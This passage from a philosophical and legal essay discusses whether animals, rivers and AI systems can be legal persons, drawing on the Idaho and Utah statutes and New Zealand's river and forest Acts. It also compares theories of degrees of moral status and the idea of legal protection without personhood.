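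| AI agent today | No | No | No | No | No, but its actions may bind its user | No, but its maker or user may be | A thing |

The adult and the AI agent are easy cases for the all-or-nothing view, because the adult has all the rights and duties of personhood and the agent has none. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems are legally objects everywhere the law has settled the matter. When an object causes harm, the law normally holds some person responsible, such as a manufacturer or owner.

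The infant is a harder case. A defender of the package could say that the infant has the full set and that a representative exercises it for her. This works for lawsuits and property, but nobody serves a prison sentence for her. Liebman cites a 2016 decision in which Utah's highest court held that children under five cannot be liable for negligence. The defender might then drop duties from the package, along with the right to vote, which children don't have. That leaves a core of basic rights that every human being has from birth, including life, liberty and the right not to be property. This is the most defensible version of the package claim, and it fits human beings well.

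The all-or-nothing view of personhood doesn't fit corporations, which have no body to protect or imprison. If corporations are persons, an entity can be a person without most of the core rights and duties. If they aren't, as Senator Kennedy told his colleagues in Utah, an entity can own property, sue and be liable without being a person. Either way, the law can combine rights and duties differently for different purposes, and it becomes difficult to explain why only companies should benefit.

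The pet's place in the table depends partly on what counts as ownership. Liebman argues that Utah's pet-trust law makes animals owners, because in a trust the trustee holds legal title while the beneficiary holds *equitable* title, a right to the benefit of the property. Kurki says more cautiously that one may argue pets can already own property. The doubt is reasonable, since Utah's statute validates a trust "for the care of" an animal and does not call the animal an owner. The law makes people spend money for a particular dog's benefit, but a sceptic could say that the dog no more owns the money than a garden owns a fund for its upkeep, although the dog, unlike the garden, has interests that the money serves.

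### A forest and a river in New Zealand

New Zealand's Parliament has created legal persons of a kind that Idaho and Utah tried to rule out. Te Urewera, the homeland of the Tūhoe people, became a government-owned national park in 1954, and Tūhoe had no formal status in relation to it. Parliament's *Te Urewera–Tūhoe Bill* (2013) proposed to put the land beyond human ownership, so that it would "effectively own itself, in perpetuity". Parliament did this for a whole forest, whereas Tammy Nichols's tree that owned itself came from a local legend.

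The bill became law in July 2014, and Te Urewera stopped being a national park. The land is now a legal entity with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person", as Ruru (2014) describes it in *Tūhoe-Crown settlement*. A board exercises the rights and bears most of the liabilities, but Environment Guide's *Te Urewera Act* lists exceptions for local property taxes, fire levies and contaminated land.

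Three years later New Zealand's Parliament gave the Whanganui River the same status. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* describes the river as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea. Two people represent the river, one nominated by the Māori tribes (*iwi*) with interests in it and the other by the government. The Act calls their office the river's "human face". It also transferred the government-owned parts of the riverbed to the river itself. According to *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019), the Act was the first legislation anywhere to declare a river a legal person, and it allows the river to sue those who harm it.

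The rest of the 2017 Act shows that Parliament did not mean "all the rights" of a human being, although the phrase sounds like the package claim. Parliament evidently did not think that the phrase "legal person" settled how other laws would treat the river, because the Act specifies this separately. The river counts as a public body under one statute and a public authority under another. It counts as an institution for charity registration, and it is a registered collector of Māori heritage objects. For tax purposes, the river and the office that represents it are the same person.

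The Act also gives the river's status more weight in some decisions than in others. When officials make decisions that affect the river, they must "recognise and provide for" its status under some statutes, but need only "have particular regard" to it under others. The practical weight of the river's personhood can therefore vary, even though the orthodox view holds that a river can't be more or less of a person.

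These statuses were modelled on the company. The explanatory note to the Te Urewera bill says that legal identity lets the law recognise a separate entity with defined rights, "as in the company model". The river is therefore something like what Utah's definition calls "a person other than an individual". Utah has the legal form that New Zealand used, but its statute forbids courts and local councils to use it for a body of water.

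New Zealand's 2017 Act also shows that legislators can do a great deal to limit the effect Nichols worried about, that personhood would keep people from using natural resources. Unless it expressly says otherwise, the Act does not limit existing private property rights in the river or affect anyone's rights to its water, fish or plants. So a legislature can make a river a person without giving it its own water, and a farmer who already has a right to irrigate can keep that right. Nichols was still right to expect some practical effects. The Act could make a new project harder to approve, because officials must take the river's status into account and the river's representatives can take part in some official decisions.

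Alexander and her co-authors would say that the river here is still an object, and that the person is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning it. Their evidence is that a legislature can create or abolish a legal person but not a river. Kurki allows that a law can either make a mountain itself a person or set up a body to manage the mountain and make that body the person. He thinks the two arrangements might work in much the same way, though their symbolism may differ.

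The wording of the 2017 Act supports the first description, because it identifies the legal person with the river as a living whole. The argument about abolition does not refute this. Repealing the Act would take away the river's status, just as outlawing a man took away his, but each had that status until then. Alexander and colleagues could answer that a river's claim to be a person depends on legislation, whereas a human being's does not. But that difference concerns why each should be a person, and it doesn't show that only one of them can be.

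Parliament's reasons were partly moral. Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land* explains that the Māori communities connected with Te Urewera, the Whanganui River and a mountain, Taranaki Maunga, regard them as ancestors, and that legal personality resulted from long negotiations over the Treaty of Waitangi. Someone who thinks that rivers have moral status and that the law should follow moral status could defend the result on that ground. A legislator who thinks a river has no moral status could still copy the arrangement because it gives someone clear authority to act for the river, and companies are legal persons for roughly the same reason.

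### Partial capacity, for the unborn and for machines

In German law, *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, means being a legal subject in only some respects. A human being's general legal capacity begins at birth. But if a man dies while his wife is pregnant, the German Civil Code treats the child as already born for inheritance purposes, provided it is later born alive. Many German lawyers say the unborn child has partial capacity. This is notable because the capacity version of the orthodox view is strongest in civil-law countries.

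Because the inheritance depends on a live birth, the law could also be read as protecting the full person who will exist later and giving the foetus no status at all. That reading would not extend to a machine. The legal scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer has nevertheless proposed partial legal capacity for AI systems, which would make them legal subjects only as far as their function as sophisticated assistants required.

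Kurki separates three questions that the phrase "AI personhood" combines: whether the system has assets and obligations separate from its owner's, whether it can make binding contracts independently or someone else can cancel them, and whether it is responsible for the harm it causes. He gives three possible answers to each, ranging from complete dependence on the owner to complete independence, which makes 27 combinations in principle. Some make little sense, such as a system that must pay for all the damage it does but has no assets. Others are easy to imagine. For example, a company might give a purchasing agent its own account, keep the power to cancel its orders, and remain responsible for any harm.

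Which rights and duties an AI system should have depends on the reason for giving it any status. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), Kurki argues that only a system of "ultimate value", roughly one that matters for its own sake, could have purely passive personhood like an infant's. A system without such value could still hold rights as the administrator of a project defined by humans, but only because it could act. On this account, moral status is necessary for some incidents of personhood, such as protection like Mari's, but not for others, such as the power to sign contracts.

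It can be hard to tell whether a statute sets a rule about a machine or gives the machine a right. Virginia gives small delivery robots on the sidewalk "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel thinks this grants rights to robots. Kurki reads it as shorthand that saves legislators from rewriting every pedestrian rule for robots, and points out that Virginia's traffic law also speaks of the rights of bicycles. Kurki seems to be correct, since a driver who ran over one of the robots would presumably have to compensate its owner. Even on Gunkel's reading, the robot would have too few incidents to count as a person under the bundle theory, though it would count as one under the orthodox view.

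Alexander, Simon and Pinard disagree more deeply with this piecemeal approach, because they think the law contains two mutually exclusive kinds of personhood. *Fictional* persons, such as corporations, exist because the law creates them to organise relations among people. *Natural* persons, such as human beings, have rights because of what they are, and the law only recognises them. If that is right, adding more rights and duties to a fictional person could never make it a natural one.

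Their distinction matters because it affects how secure a right is. A legislature may dissolve a type of company when it stops being useful, but it may not withdraw a child's right to life for that reason. If a machine could suffer, its protection against suffering should not depend on its usefulness either. The bundle theory alone doesn't determine which rights should be this secure. But the distinction is about the reasons for rights, and it leaves open whether all beings with rights of the natural kind must have the same ones, so a being might have a secure right not to suffer but no right to vote.

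Alexander and colleagues also think that treating every future AI system as an object could make the law incoherent. They ask what would happen if people tried to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. Under the bundle theory, these are separate problems. A legislature could require a trustee to spend the inheritance on the robot's maintenance, as Utah does with money for a pet, and still refuse to allow the marriage.

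### What exactly do Idaho and Utah forbid?

Both statutes are written as if a government could grant or refuse personhood in a single act. Liebman argues that this makes no sense if personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties, and he tests three ways of reading the statutes.

On the strictest reading of the Idaho and Utah personhood statutes, nonhumans may not have any incident of personhood. Liebman replies that animals in both states already have some. Idaho makes it a crime to kill an animal intentionally and without just cause, and in Utah killing an animal without a legal privilege is aggravated cruelty. These laws give animals some protection for their lives, and Utah's pet-trust law arguably gives them property too. The personhood statutes do not purport to repeal any of these laws.

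A defender of the strict reading could deny that the cruelty laws provide a real incident of personhood. Kurki's list includes strong protection of life and liberty, but these laws have exceptions for agriculture and research. Liebman acknowledges that the protections may fall short of what the bundle theory requires, but he thinks a right to go on living when no exception applies is still significant. The pet trust is harder to dismiss if the animal's interest in the money counts as property, because owning property is itself an incident of personhood.

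Legislators' statements and drafts are better evidence against the strict reading. Walt Brooks told the Utah House that legislators could "enhance the rights of other entities like a lake or stream" if they wanted to, and that they had done so before. If Utah's legislators had wanted to prohibit every individual right as well, they could have copied the wording of North Dakota's draft from the year before.

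The most lenient reading is that nonhumans may not have *all* the incidents together. Liebman objects that many human beings do not have them all either. Small children in Utah don't, and neither does an Idaho defendant whose mental illness prevents him from forming criminal intent. In 2022 Idaho's highest court held that a man accused of a stabbing could offer evidence that he had thought his victim was an alien from another planet. A defendant who lacks the intent that a crime requires isn't guilty of it, but he keeps his constitutional right to due process. So someone can be a person without having every incident.

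This reading would also make the statutes nearly useless. A judge could comply with them by declining to make a chimpanzee liable for damage, while still giving it liberty, property and the power to sue, which is at least as much as any advocate has asked for.

The remaining reading is that the statutes bar nonhumans from having *enough* incidents to become persons. This fits the bundle theory best, but neither statute specifies how many are enough. Liebman asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not to property, or whether a city could tax an AI system without giving it any rights. He concludes that on this reading the statutes are "hopelessly vague".

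Vagueness alone is not a strong objection. Judges routinely decide whether a driver took reasonable care or a punishment was cruel, and they manage because many cases are clear. A court could likewise rule that a river with all the Whanganui's rights and duties is over the threshold and a dog protected only by a cruelty law is under it. A more serious problem is that one right would probably not be enough to cross the threshold. Lawyers for Happy the elephant asked only for liberty, so a Utah judge could grant a similar petition without making the elephant a person. Brooks used Happy's case to argue for the bill, so it would be strange if the law permitted what Happy's lawyers wanted.

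### A reading that works better

The statutes make more sense if personhood is a yes-or-no status that carries different rights and duties for different holders. Citizenship works this way. A six-year-old and her grandmother are both citizens, although only one of them can vote, and a law against becoming a citizen by purchase is still clear. Similarly, granting an elephant personhood could mean including her wherever the law refers to "persons" in general. A judge in Utah could not then apply a rule about any person's liberty to an elephant, but he could enforce a law that protects elephants by name, because that would not require calling them persons.

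This interpretation is consistent with the cruelty laws and the pet-trust law, which name animals directly, and with Utah's definition, which allows for persons with different rights. It also explains why Brooks and Kennedy thought the Legislature could give rights to a lake. On this interpretation, the package claim is false even though personhood itself is binary.

Some cases would remain difficult. Suppose a city council in Utah gave a creek a right to flow and appointed a guardian to sue on its behalf, but never used the word "person". The ordinance might be valid because it would name the creek directly. But the state could argue that the council had recognised personhood in substance, since the creek would have several of the incidents that made the Whanganui a person. Utah's definition doesn't clearly settle the dispute. A law like Florida's would settle it, because it forbids local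 governments to grant nature any legal rights.

Liebman considers a simpler defence of the statutes, that "person" just means "human being". He answers that this identifies the persons without explaining what a person is, much as a list of a club's members does not explain what membership involves. He is right, but legislators often define a word by listing what it covers, and they do not have to provide a theory of it. A more basic problem with the definition is that Utah and Idaho both treat corporations as persons.

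Legislators also don't have to accept Kurki's theory. He developed it to explain how lawyers already use the idea of a legal person, and a legislature can give the term a different meaning by statute. Liebman thinks the mismatch shows that the legislators' conception of personhood is incoherent. That fairly describes some of the speeches, such as Kennedy's remarks about corporations. But to show that the *statutes* are incoherent, he would need to find a conflict with the rest of Idaho's or Utah's law, and there is little conflict if the statutes only prevent courts and councils from adding nonhumans to the general class of persons.

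A legislator could accept Kurki's bundle theory and still think that only human beings and their organisations should have most of the incidents of personhood, but she would need a reason for withholding each one. A lake's inability to vote is not a reason to stop it from owning its bed, and a cow's inability to drive is irrelevant to whether someone should be able to sue on her behalf when her owner starves her.

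## The case for degrees of moral status

A legislator who considers each legal right for dogs separately needs some idea of how much a dog's interests count against those of the people who own it or experiment on it. Many people would say that a dog matters, but less than a human. Whatever they think about legal personhood, they reject the all-or-nothing view of moral status. But "less" can mean several things, and what we owe the dog depends partly on which meaning is right.

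### Four ways to count a dog

Philosophers in this debate usually call a being a "person" if it is self-aware and can reason, whatever its species or legal status. The simplest way to give animals a lower moral status is to recognise two levels, one for persons and one for all other sentient beings. A dog's pain then counts for less than the same pain in a woman, but as much as the same pain in a mouse.

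Most of us think that murdering a melancholy old man is as wrong as murdering a cheerful young one, although the young man loses more. In *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), Jeff McMahan explains how he had tried to preserve this conviction with a *two-tier view* of killing. On this view, we owe the same respect to every individual above a certain level of mental ability, the "threshold of respect", and all wrongful killings of innocent victims above it are equally wrong. Below it, the wrongness of a killing depends on how strong an interest the victim had in staying alive, so killing a dog is usually worse than killing a lizard. Strictly speaking, the animals differ in the strength of this interest, not in status.

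Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, thinks that moral status comes in degrees. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, he starts from the ideas that the features that make a being matter come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should count for more unless something special prevents it. On this view, a person counts for more than a dog, and a dog for more than a fish. Sebo (2019), reviewing the book in which Kagan develops this view, lists four features that raise an individual's status: its capacity for welfare, its capacity to set and pursue goals, what it could become, and what it could have been. One formula Kagan considers multiplies an individual's welfare by its status.

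Peter Singer rejects both degrees of moral status and the human-only line. Under his principle of equal consideration, the same interest counts equally whoever has it, so if a dog and a woman are in equal pain, their pain matters equally. *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?* (Allegri, 2021) quotes Singer's conclusion that conscious animals have "a fundamentally equal moral status". This doesn't require treating dogs and humans alike, because a dog has no interest in going to school and may lose less than a human by dying.

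### Unequal weight or unequal interests

That last possibility makes the phrase "degree of moral status" ambiguous. Allegri sets out two meanings that the American philosopher David DeGrazia distinguished. On the *unequal consideration* model, an interest gets less weight when it belongs to a being of lower status. On the *unequal interests* model, equal interests get equal weight, but a being with a more complex mind often has more at stake.

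DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, compare a human being and a cat. Like McMahan and Singer, they think the human would normally lose more by dying, because she would lose projects and friendships and has stronger psychological ties to her future. Confining both to a house would also harm the human more, even if both wanted to go out. Someone who gives equal weight to equal interests can therefore think it worse to kill or confine the human than the cat. But if the two suffer equally, only unequal consideration can make the cat's suffering matter less.

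DeGrazia used to think that a being with less at stake has a lower status, and he described his view as equal consideration with unequal status. Singer would describe the same facts as equal status. Rossi (2010), in *Is Equal Moral Consideration Really Compatible with Unequal Moral Status?*, questions whether DeGrazia's two claims are compatible, while Allegri thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Allegri seems to be right, because the two sides could agree about everything we owe to every animal. The important disagreement is over whether a pain counts for less because of who feels it.

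### The same pain and a death, scored

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on this. Suppose a woman and a dog have equally bad toothaches, each of which reduces welfare by 10 units. If the woman died today, she would lose 40 years worth 100 units each, or 4,000. The dog would lose 5 years worth 40 units each, or 200. Suppose also that we weight every nonperson's interests at 0.5 under the two-level view, and a dog's at 0.3 and a mouse's at 0.1 under Kagan's hierarchy. For the all-or-nothing view, we use the human-only form.

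| View | Woman's pain | Dog's pain | Woman's death | Dog's death | Dogs' deaths that outweigh hers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 10 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | No number |
| Two levels | 10 | 5 | 4,000 | 100 | 41 |
| McMahan's two-tier view | 10 | 10, if pains count equally | Not scored, because respect forbids killing her | 200 | No number, if saving them means killing her |
| Kagan's hierarchy | 10 | 3 | 4,000 | 60 | 67 |
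| Equal consideration | 10 | 10 | 4,000 | 200 | 21 |

On every view, a rescuer who can save only the woman or the dog from drowning should save the woman. Even with equal consideration, her death is twenty times as great a loss as the dog's. On every view that counts the dog at all, it is also wrong to kill it to make a meal slightly tastier. If the better taste is worth 5 units, the dog's death outweighs it whether that death counts for 60, 100 or 200 units. The killing does no wrong to the dog only on the all-or-nothing view.

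The views differ on whether the woman or the dog should get the painkiller if there is only one dose. The woman should get it on the all-or-nothing view, the two-level view and Kagan's hierarchy. On the equal consideration view, one might as well toss a coin. McMahan's two-tier view is about killing, so it doesn't settle who should get the dose. Elsewhere, McMahan discusses the idea that reasons to prevent suffering vary in strength with the victim's status, which would make the reason to relieve the dog's pain weaker.

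Suppose a scientist could spare the woman a pain of 4 by causing the dog a pain of 10. Equal consideration rules this out, and so does the two-level view, on which the dog's pain counts for 5. On Kagan's hierarchy it counts for 3, so the experiment produces the better result. The weights matter here at least as much as whether there are two levels or many.

The weights matter for the tastier meal too. If a dog's weight were 0.02, its death would count for only 4 and the meal would outweigh it. Kagan would reject a weight that low. He calls our present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and thinks that animals count for far more than we admit. But he concedes that he has not worked out the arguments needed to condemn that treatment on a hierarchical theory. Someone who accepts degrees of status could defend factory farming by choosing a small enough weight, which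 equal consideration does not allow.

Many people will find it shocking that as few as 21 dogs could outweigh a woman's life. That result comes from adding up welfare, as utilitarians do, and not from equal consideration alone. Someone could give equal weight to equal interests and still hold that a woman has a right that no total benefit to dogs can override.

### Does the dog's toothache matter less?

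In Kagan's own example, a person and a mouse both have a toothache. He finds himself "strongly inclined" to give the painkiller to the person, and thinks her higher status explains why. But in a passage that Allegri quotes, he admits that the explanation may instead be that her toothache is the greater harm, since she will remember it and the mouse may forget its own at once. Because it is very hard to imagine two pains that are equal in every way, an intuition about the example may be about unequal pains.

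Kagan has a better argument about fairness. Many people think we should give priority to whoever is worse off. Suppose a struggling man has a life worth 40 units and a contented mouse has one worth 5. The mouse is much worse off, so if the two have equal status, it should get help first, which seems absurd. As Sebo reports the argument, Kagan thinks people who hold such principles can avoid the absurdity only by letting the strength of a claim depend partly on whose claim it is, which is already a hierarchy. This is a problem for someone who combines equal status with priority for the worse off, but not for Singer, because a utilitarian wants the greatest total welfare and gives no extra weight to those who have less.

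A similar difficulty arises for people who think it wrong to kill one innocent being to save another. If a fish had the same right to life as a human, it would be wrong to kill a fish to save a human. Kagan lets the strength of the right vary with status, so that a fish has one but a modest benefit to others can override it. DeGrazia and Millum likewise think that a parent whose house is full of disease-carrying rodents, and who has tried every other way of removing them, may kill them to protect her two children. But they would explain this without giving less weight to the rodents' interests. On their view, an animal with no real awareness of itself over time has no rights that block such trade-offs, though its interests still count equally in deciding which trade-off is best.

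Sebo distrusts the intuitions behind all these arguments because people underestimate what animals can feel, favour their own species, and would have to change much of their lives if animals had a higher status. Kagan could correct for this by rounding animals' status up, but we would be using the same biased intuitions to decide how much to round. This bias is a good reason to give Kagan's examples less weight, but it does not show that equal status is correct, since biased intuitions can still be right.

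In the positive argument for equal weight, DeGrazia and Millum ask why being a person should make a given amount of suffering matter more. Sentience is clearly relevant, because without it there would be no suffering, and the size of a loss is clearly relevant to how bad a death is. But it is much less clear why a woman's ability to plan a career should make her toothache matter more than a dog's, once we have allowed for any planning the toothache disrupts. Kagan would answer that agency is one of the things that make a being matter at all, so a being with more agency should matter more. One can accept that agency helps make a being matter and still doubt that it affects the importance of a toothache.

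The philosopher Nicolas Delon adds that Kagan's method counts capacity for welfare twice. The woman's greater capacity is part of the reason that her death is a loss of 4,000 units and the dog's a loss of only 200. If the dog's lesser capacity also lowers its status, its score falls again, to 60. Kagan could avoid this objection by basing status on agency alone, but his argument would then depend entirely on the disputed claim that agency is relevant to status.

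So the case for degrees of moral status is stronger for killing than for causing pain. Allegri similarly gives equal weight to equal pains but thinks the value of an individual's life rises with the complexity of their mind.

### If abilities set status, people are unequal too

The main objection to Kagan's hierarchy is that it would rank people as well as animals. If greater mental ability brings higher status, then differences between human adults in memory, foresight and self-control must matter too. Suppose one man has a status of 1 and his neighbour has a status of 0.98. If their toothaches are equally painful, his counts for 10 and hers for 9.8, so he should get the only painkiller. People with severe cognitive disabilities, who are central to the argument from marginal cases, would presumably rank lower still.

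The ranking would also extend above humans. Suppose the superior visitors from space whom Bernard Williams imagined have a status of 3. A painful experiment that harmed a human being by 10 units and spared a visitor 4 would then be an improvement, since the visitor's 4 would count for 12. The visitors could do to us roughly what the scientist could do to the dog. Kagan calls the possibility of such beings "a humbling one" but not an unacceptable one, and Sebo notes Kagan's further reply that they would still have strong duties to us. That is only a little reassuring, because on Kagan's theory we also have strong duties to dogs.

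Singer's principle of equal consideration would protect us better against the experiment, but it does not entirely avoid the problem of superior beings. In the lifeboat, if a visitor could expect a thousand years of rich experience, its death would be a greater loss than a human being's, and a rescuer who compared the losses would save the visitor.

McMahan lists seven challenges to his own two-tier view and considers them all powerful. A threshold seems to keep human beings equal because differences above it don't count, but it is unclear why having more ability makes no difference if having enough gives someone full status. A child's mind develops gradually, so it is hard to believe that she became everyone's equal on a particular day. No threshold seems to include very young children and exclude every animal, because one low enough to include the children would seem to include chimpanzees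 too.

Other challenges concern the size of the victim's loss. Breaking someone's leg is worse than breaking his toe, and knocking him unconscious for a year is worse than doing so for a day. Death takes much the same thing from him as unconsciousness does, conscious life, so why should it make no difference whether a killer takes a day from him or sixty years? If a runaway train had to hit either a 90-year-old or a 20-year-old, many people would turn it toward the 90-year-old, because the older person would lose less. If the size of the loss matters in that choice, it is puzzling that it should not matter in a murder.

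McMahan's revised account has three tiers. Below a lower threshold, we may weigh beings' interests against one another in the ordinary way. Above a higher threshold, everyone has the same very strong protection. Between the two are young children, many people with severe cognitive disabilities and some of the higher animals. Status itself comes in degrees in this middle tier. The more developed an individual's mind is, the more harm to others sacrificing that individual must prevent to be justified. A child therefore reaches equality gradually, and the last step is as small as the ones before it.

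But McMahan sees a new problem with the higher threshold. If someone may sacrifice a man just above it to save a thousand beings just below it, the threshold does little to protect him. If not, a tiny difference in ability outweighs a thousand lives. Removing the threshold would solve the problem by letting status rise with ability among adults too, but McMahan calls that result "profoundly counterintuitive". He does not choose a solution, and says the whole problem leaves him "profoundly uncomfortable".

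### Points inside a circle

John Rawls proposed a way to base equality on an ability that people have unequally. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he observed that all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, although some are closer to the centre. He called being inside the circle a *range property*. He based equality on the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice, and held that anyone with the required minimum is owed equal justice, even if others have more of it.

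The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron develops the idea in *One Another's Equals* (2017). In one of his examples, Hoboken, on the edge of New Jersey, is no less in the state than Princeton, which is well inside it. The state's laws apply equally to both.

This shows that equal status is compatible with unequal ability, but not that people have equal status, since one can draw a range on any scale. All students who score above 70 in an exam are equally above 70, but a university may still prefer the one who scored 95. Waldron recognises that we need a reason to care about the range instead of the position within it. For New Jersey, the reason is jurisdiction, because a state's laws have to begin and end somewhere.

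There may be a similar reason for persons. Anyone who can understand a promise and answer for breaking it is bound by her promises, and a cleverer person is no more bound than she is. So it is plausible that the two have equal standing to make demands on each other. It is less clear that this tells us anything about how much their pain matters, or about a being who cannot promise anything. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* states the remaining worry that it seems arbitrary to give a status to one being and deny it to another that has only slightly less of the relevant property. It is harder for a being to accept an arbitrary denial of its right to life than for Hoboken's residents to accept an arbitrary border.

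The range property is more helpful in the case of the visitors from space. If full status requires only a certain minimum, the visitors exceed it by more than we do, but their status is no higher than ours. They might claim, however, that there is a higher threshold, which they meet and we don't. To refute them, we would have to explain why our threshold matters and theirs doesn't, using reasons that a dog's advocate could not use against us.

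The range property also gives little support to the human-only line. A rational nonhuman visitor would be inside Rawls's circle, and we could also draw a wider circle, with a lesser status, that includes dogs. Kagan finds it hard to see why small differences in ability should stop mattering only within the range that ordinary humans occupy. He thinks it more plausible that there are several such ranges, each with its own status.

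The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2014) also starts from the idea that people's equality depends on their being rational, and he thinks one version of that idea can hold even though some people are more rational than others. He leaves two options open, one of which is to accept that people have equal status in one respect and unequal status in another. A defender of equality who took this option would have to say which respect matters for which decision. For example, two women might have an equal claim not to be killed even if they were unequal in some other way.

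### Kagan's broad steps

Kagan's solution is *practical realism*, which means judging possible moral rules by how well agents with our limited knowledge and motivation could follow them. If the rules recognised a hundred levels of status, it would be very hard to decide which animal belongs on which level, and we would make many mistakes. Kagan therefore expects the best rules to recognise about four to six levels, with all ordinary human adults on the same one.

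As a rough illustration, he suggests that below persons there might be a level for great apes, dolphins, whales and squid, and another for dogs, pigs and parrots. Rabbits, cows and squirrels might come next, followed by most birds, fish and reptiles, and then by insects and spiders. We would normally assign an animal to its level by species, because nobody can test every animal's mind, but we would make exceptions in obvious cases. If a vitamin enabled a golden retriever to write poetry and discuss its plans for the summer, we should give the dog a person's status.

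On this view, species matters in practice but not in principle. This explains why a sensible rule might treat all ordinary people as equals even if their abilities differ. Kagan thinks that one level would almost certainly still cover ordinary people even if we could manage two or three times as many levels, because their abilities vary so little compared with the whole range from flies to people.

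But Kagan's levels may give people equality for the wrong reason. Most of us think a man and his cleverer neighbour are equals, not that the difference in their status is too small to bother with. According to Sebo, whether the levels are literally true or only a useful fiction depends on the moral theory behind them. If they are a fiction, the neighbour does have a different status and we have agreed to ignore it. Kagan is fairly comfortable with this, but McMahan finds it "virtually unthinkable" to justify equality only by the good effects of treating people as equals.

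Under this solution, Kagan thinks the best rules might give some people with severe disabilities a lower status, though he adds that we are bad at identifying borderline cases and may be unable to follow rules that rank people this way. He leaves open whether anyone outside the most extreme cases would fall below the ordinary level, because that depends partly on facts about human psychology that he does not claim to know.

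### What equal weight leaves unequal

The view that equal interests always have equal weight avoids ranking people's pains. On this view, the man and his neighbour have an equal claim to the painkiller, and so does a person with a severe cognitive disability who is in equal pain. Allegri counts this as an advantage over Kagan's theory.

Deaths are harder for equal consideration to account for. The woman in the example would lose 4,000 units, while a woman with ten similar years left would lose 1,000. If the wrongness of killing depended only on the victim's interests, killing the first woman would be four times as bad. McMahan tried to avoid this conclusion with his threshold of respect. Equal consideration therefore needs an addition to explain why all murders are equally wrong, if they are.

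DeGrazia and Millum also appeal to rights. They think a person has a *narrative identity*, an understanding of herself as someone with a past, a future and something like a life story. Their example is Abe, a former rower who has just become a father and wants above all to bring up his children. His country might make many spectators happy by conscripting him to train for the Olympics, but it would wreck the life he had planned. People need rights against such trade-offs so that they can pursue their plans securely. An animal that lived entirely from moment to moment would have no such plans to protect.

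On this account, the woman's right to life could outweigh the deaths of 21 dogs even though a dog's pain counts as much as hers. But awareness of oneself over time also comes in degrees. DeGrazia and Millum accept this and give animals that have some of it weaker rights, which a smaller benefit to others can override. They let the strength of rights vary by degree, but not the weight of interests. That seems reasonable, because the rights protect something that some beings have more of. DeGrazia and Millum still need something like Rawls's circle to explain why two people with unequally developed life stories should have equally strong rights.

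### From moral status to a statute

A legislature that accepted the two-level view would write one set of protections for persons and another for all other sentient animals. Mice and dogs would have the same claim to protection from the same injury. Under McMahan's two-tier view, the law would almost never permit killing an innocent person to benefit others, while someone who killed an animal would need a reason in proportion to what the animal lost. His revised account would add stronger protection for animals with more developed minds.

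Kagan's hierarchy suggests a few classes, probably divided by species. In his illustration pigs share a level with dogs, so legislators who followed it would have trouble justifying a cruelty law that protected dogs but exempted pig farms. Equal consideration would require stricter rules about pain. If the law required an anaesthetic before an operation on a dog, it would have to require one for a pig that would otherwise suffer as much. Legislators could still punish murder far more severely than the killing of a pig, because a murder victim normally loses more.

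None of this determines whether a dog should be a legal person. A legislature could adopt any of these schemes by naming the animals it wanted to protect, and the Idaho and Utah statutes would probably not prevent it. But all four schemes rule out the inference that an animal has no claim on us because it is not a person. They are also hard to apply to creatures such as insects, since a legislator may not know whether insects feel anything.

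A legislature that believes in degrees of moral status does not have to write them into law. Drivers differ in skill, but the same speed limit applies to all of them because police could not enforce a separate limit for each. Kagan's reasons for having only a few levels are even stronger for officials, who must apply rules to strangers. McMahan thinks it would be "dangerously invidious" to proclaim that people with greater abilities have a higher status, even if it were true, because others would abuse the idea, as they have abused past rankings of human beings.

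There may also be a less defensive reason for legal equality. *Constructing Moral Equality* argues that moral equality is part of a status we confer on one another, not something we discover by examining each person's properties. A legislature could then make people equal in law without proving that they are equal in anything else. But people who confer a status may also decide to withhold it, a problem Laurence Tribe raised about infants and comatose patients. A constitution can make the status harder to withhold, but it can't make it independent of everyone's decisions.

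## The case for legal protection without personhood

Most countries that punish cruelty to dogs have never declared dogs persons. Some lawyers see protection without personhood as an unfinished reform that courts will complete by recognising animals as persons. Others think it is sound in principle, because the law can protect a being for its own sake, and even give it rights, without making it a person.

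The traditional view does not allow for rights without personhood. Peter Malanczuk, in *International organizations, individuals, companies, groups*, treats "legal person" and "subject of the law" as interchangeable terms. He concludes that rules against cruelty are made for the benefit of animals but "do not confer any rights" on them. If the two terms mean the same thing, anything that has a right is a person. The Polish legal philosopher Tomasz Pietrzykowski distinguishes between the two terms.

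### Subjects of law that are not persons

Pietrzykowski distinguishes two kinds of right-holder. A person can have rights that involve making choices, such as the right to marry or sign a contract. A sentient creature that cannot make such choices still has interests, and the law can give it rights that protect them. He calls this creature a *non-personal subject of law*. In *Foundations of Animal Law* (2023), he says he developed the idea with the zoologist Andrzej Elżanowski. Their article, *Animals as Non-personal Carriers* (2013), allows that great apes may, with some limitations, count as persons. It describes most other vertebrates as agents that are not aware of their own agency, which "does not necessarily diminish the intrinsic value of their lives". The article proposes giving vertebrates legal rights, though much narrower ones than humans have.

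For Pietrzykowski, the central right is to have one's interests considered in decisions that affect one. An official deciding whether to license a new kind of lorry for transporting pigs, for example, would have to weigh the pigs' interest in not overheating against the haulier's interest in cheap transport. She could still approve the lorry, but her decision would be legally defective if she ignored the pigs' interest, just as a decision to approve a new road might be if she ignored the neighbours' objections.

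An infant cannot make legal choices either, so this distinction seems to put infants in the same category as pigs. Pietrzykowski avoids this by using different criteria for humans and other animals, so that every human being remains a person. He admits that this is modestly speciesist. Still, anyone who accepts that all human beings should be guaranteed personhood can accept his scheme, since it adds a category for animals without taking anything from infants.

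The proposal is weaker on how much the pigs would gain. A right to be considered does not determine how much weight the official must give them. The principles of animal law that Pietrzykowski identifies include "relative respect" for the economic and cultural reasons for exploiting animals, and an official could cite those reasons in nearly every case.

### Simple and fundamental rights

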